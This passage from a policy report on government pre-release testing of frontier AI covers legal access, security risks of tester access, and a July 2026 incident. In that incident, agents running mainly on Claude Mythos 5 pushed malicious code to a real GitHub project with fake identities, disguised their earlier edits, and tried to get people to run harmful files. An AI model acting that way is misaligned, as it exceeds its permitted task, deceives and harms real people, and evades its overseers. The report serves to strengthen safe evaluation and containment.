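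These proposals would have been hard to apply to Mythos 5.1. Britain could most naturally make testing a condition of sale there, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so that rule would not have covered it. A better-drafted law would cover the weights instead of the product. Fable 5.1 had the same weights and was on general release, so Britain could have insisted on testing the unprotected version before anyone in the country used Fable. Anthropic would then have had to choose between a British law and a White House request, and it might well have kept Fable out of Britain for a while, which a British government would have to be willing to accept. An American law would not have this problem, because the leading developers are in the United States, but the June order explicitly avoids creating one.

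The two positions can be combined. A law could guarantee the basics for closed models (open-weight ones need no permission), such as a version with its safeguards removed, at least 20 working days to test it and a description of any later training. Deeper cooperation could remain voluntary. The separate regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute would let AISI remain a tester that imposes no penalties. Some companies would still become more guarded, knowing that AISI's findings could reach the regulator. That drawback seems worth accepting, because without such a law a government can lose access to the most capable model within a week, as Britain did, and have no legal means of regaining it.

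## The security risks of deeper access and how they are reduced

A law that guaranteed testers an unprotected model would also give more people access to it, and companies have serious reasons to keep that number small.

Theft of the weights would do the most lasting damage. A company can suspend an account or repair a filter, but it can't recall a copied file or monitor how a thief uses it. If the model can attack a corporate network by itself, one leak would give criminals and hostile states an ability the company had offered only to vetted customers. This could happen even if the tester is loyal. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model it was still developing, to approved outside researchers, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

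A competitor can gain a great deal without the weights. Companies spend years working out how to select training data and shape a model's behaviour, and an evaluator who has read about those methods will still know them after changing jobs. Findings about safeguards are sensitive because attackers could use them. A company can use AISI's description of a universal jailbreak to repair its safeguards, but anyone else who obtained the description before the repair was finished could use it to bypass them.

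A tester's account may be worth stealing. If it gives access to a helpful-only model with the classifiers off and no risk of a ban, a thief could use the model's full hacking ability without stealing the weights. The company can at least close the account once it notices the theft. An institute that tests every leading model may hold several such accounts, which makes it an attractive target.

Outsiders also account for a larger share of the remaining risk as a company's own security improves. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access to the weights has a 0.2% chance per year of losing control of their credentials. With 100 employees, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, and adding ten testers raises it to about 20%. If the company reduces the number of employees with access to 10, the chance is about 2%, and adding ten testers doubles it to about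 4%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive, begun that April, in which about 150 product engineers left their usual work to help with security, reliability and privacy. The drive reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data.

### Which access creates which risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks that come with each kind of access. The study, done for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) with support from Google, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps an attack, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly.

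| What the tester can do or see | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Bypass of safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
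| See the training data | Not rated | High | Low | Medium | High |
| See the company's own test results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

Changing a model's internals is considered the riskiest kind of access, and prompting the model or seeing test results the least risky. Even prompting is somewhat risky, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a rival model. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. Stolen passwords, and accounts left open after a test ends, make every other risk worse.

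The high risk rating for changing a model's internals is awkward because fine-tuning, which changes them, is also the best-supported way to uncover hidden abilities. Part of the danger is that an intruder could plant a backdoor or weaken a safeguard in a model that later users receive. A company can largely avoid this by letting the tester fine-tune a separate copy and deleting it afterwards. Until it is deleted, the copy needs the same protection as any model without safeguards.

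The ratings don't transfer directly to AISI or CAISI because the study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers and excludes government regulators and law enforcement. Government testers may have stricter vetting and more secure buildings than a small nonprofit, but foreign intelligence services have more reason to attack them. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples come from outside model evaluation, and none involves a theft through a government tester.

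For misuse testing, the larger gap is that the ratings don't separate prompts to a public product from prompts to a helpful-only model. An intruder who reaches the helpful-only model has no refusals left to bypass, so a "medium" rating for the risk of real-world harm seems too low. The study also focuses on what people might do with access and mostly sets aside misbehaviour by the model itself. Two months after RUSI published it, a model's own actions caused the most serious known incident in a government test.

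### The July 2026 incident

In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare one of its simulated networks with a new one. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

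The agent, which was running on Claude Mythos 5, had looked up the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files and messages meant to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

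AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's later review covered only Mythos 5 and found such actions in 9 of 43 runs. The two counts agree for that model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

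The overall rate of 8% combines rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model's rate is a good estimate of how often it would do this elsewhere, because the nine runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and some later agents built on what it had left.

AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The agents used an internet connection AISI had given them, so they did not need to break out of the test environment, and none did.

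### What AISI and Anthropic blamed

AISI blamed its own set-up as well as the models' persistence. It had not told the agents to stay away from real people, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the permitted task. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents went outside the task even when they had everything they needed.

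It is hard to believe that AISI took part in a publicity stunt, because it has no model to sell and published a list of its own mistakes. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether this summer's incidents were staged to advertise the developers' tools.

In a separate set of incidents, Claude models reached real computer systems during tests built by an outside partner. According to Anthropic, the internet connection was accidental, and the partner's instructions had told the models that they were offline. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task, and a willingness to do harm for a narrow goal.

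Both organisations published further analyses on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model has written that it thinks everything is simulated.

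When Anthropic replayed the original run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% applies only from that point in the run, so it doesn't conflict with the 21% of full runs that went wrong. Anthropic also said the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. That is reassuring about the public product, but a capability test has to run without those safeguards.

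It is unclear whether newer models are safer to test. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test (XenoSpectrum, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*). If they recognised the test, the improvement might disappear in a more convincing test. AISI also found, however, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

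The lesson of the incident is that anyone who tests an unguarded agent, inside or outside a company, has to contain it. The incident is a weak reason to keep outsiders away from models. No weights or trade secrets leaked, and the agents did all this through prompts and tools, without anyone at AISI seeing the models' internals. Companies have had similar trouble in their own tests. Kumari reports that in July, OpenAI models in internal testing got past controls meant to block internet access, in an intrusion that reached data and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

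### What changed by October

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. Most testing then resumed, although AISI described the security work as only a first phase. Because of the pause, AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before the model's release on September 1, even with access.

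Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and resumed them by the end of August under new conditions. By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model's API. Before the evaluation, testers confirm that the challenge can be solved, and ask the model to try to escape the environment under close supervision. The prompt has to set limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because if it falsely says there is no connection, the model may doubt that anything it sees is real. During the evaluation, a monitor checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model exceeds its limits.

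These conditions seem reasonable, though they make tests less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. Monitoring the model's reasoning makes testing safer, but it requires more access because testers need the reasoning trace, which ordinary customers of Fable 5 never receive in raw form.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Governments also have secrets to protect in these tests, especially their classified questions about weapons. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of a tester's queries to catch attempts to copy a model. Such a review is sensible for private evaluators, but it could expose a government's classified questions to the developer.

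A company can let testers examine a model's internals and fine-tune it while keeping the weights on its own servers, so the weights can't be stolen from the testers. To do this, it adds functions to its API. A tester can send a prompt and request the activations at one layer, for example, and the server runs the model and returns the numbers. For fine-tuning, the tester uploads examples, the company's software trains a separate copy of the model, and the tester sends prompts to that copy.

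The measurements can still reveal part of the model. To score every possible next piece of text, a language model typically multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix. If the list has 8,000 entries and there are 100,000 possible pieces of text, each full set of scores has 100,000 numbers but is a combination of the same 8,000 columns of the matrix. After collecting a little over 8,000 sufficiently varied sets, a tester could work out the size of the list and recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. The matrix is only the model's last layer, and the company can make the calculation much harder by returning only the few highest scores or limiting requests.

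This arrangement takes engineering time from the company, and testers can measure only what the company has built functions for. Testers also have to trust that the server ran the right model, and their questions pass through the company's machines. Government testers have used a partial version on leading products, with Anthropic giving them live scores from its classifiers. It seems to be untried for the model's own activations and gradients.

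Testers can instead work at the company's offices, on its machines, and take away only what it has checked. A stolen password is then of little use outside the building, and testers can ask the engineers questions. But testers have to load their tests onto equipment the company controls, which is a poor fit for classified questions, and the company gains some influence over the findings by checking what leaves. Travel and supervision also take up staff time on both sides. There seems to be no public record of AISI or CAISI examining a leading model's internals this way.

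A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The company and the government first inspect and approve the program that will run the test. The processor loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the approved program. The company then sends its weights and the government sends its questions, both encrypted. The program runs the test, releases only the results both sides agreed to release, and erases the rest. It could also record a fingerprint of the weights so that officials could later check whether the company released the version they tested.

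The main drawback of an enclave is that testers may see too little. AISI reads transcripts to catch cheating, and METR found faulty tasks by reading failed runs, so testers would miss both problems if the enclave released only scores. The company and the tester could agree to release full transcripts to the tester, though a company worried about copying might object. Cyber tests are even harder to run this way, because the simulated network has to fit inside the enclave or connect to it from outside. Large models also need many chips that all support enclaves, and attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

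CAISI has worked during 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for using data and models without handing them over. No government seems to have published results from testing a leading closed model in an enclave, so enclave testing is still better suited to a trial with simple question sets than to the main pre-release test.

A government can best protect its test questions in its own classified facility, on a network cut off from the public internet. An agent tested there could not have reached GitHub. But the company has to send its model's weights into the facility or provide a secure link to them, so the safety of its most valuable property depends partly on the government's security. Its engineers may also lack the clearance to learn what the testers found, which would make faults harder to fix. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, but it isn't public which leading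 models, if any, have undergone it.

**Staff vetting.** All of these arrangements depend on the people who use them. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators, requiring hardware keys to log in, and making credentials expire automatically when a test ends. The account controls are easy to adopt, but vetting slows hiring and rules out some skilled people. AISI and CAISI presumably vet the staff who test leading models, given how sensitive the work is. Vetting protects against spies and careless insiders, but it would have made no difference in July, when the agent used the internet connection AISI's staff had given it.
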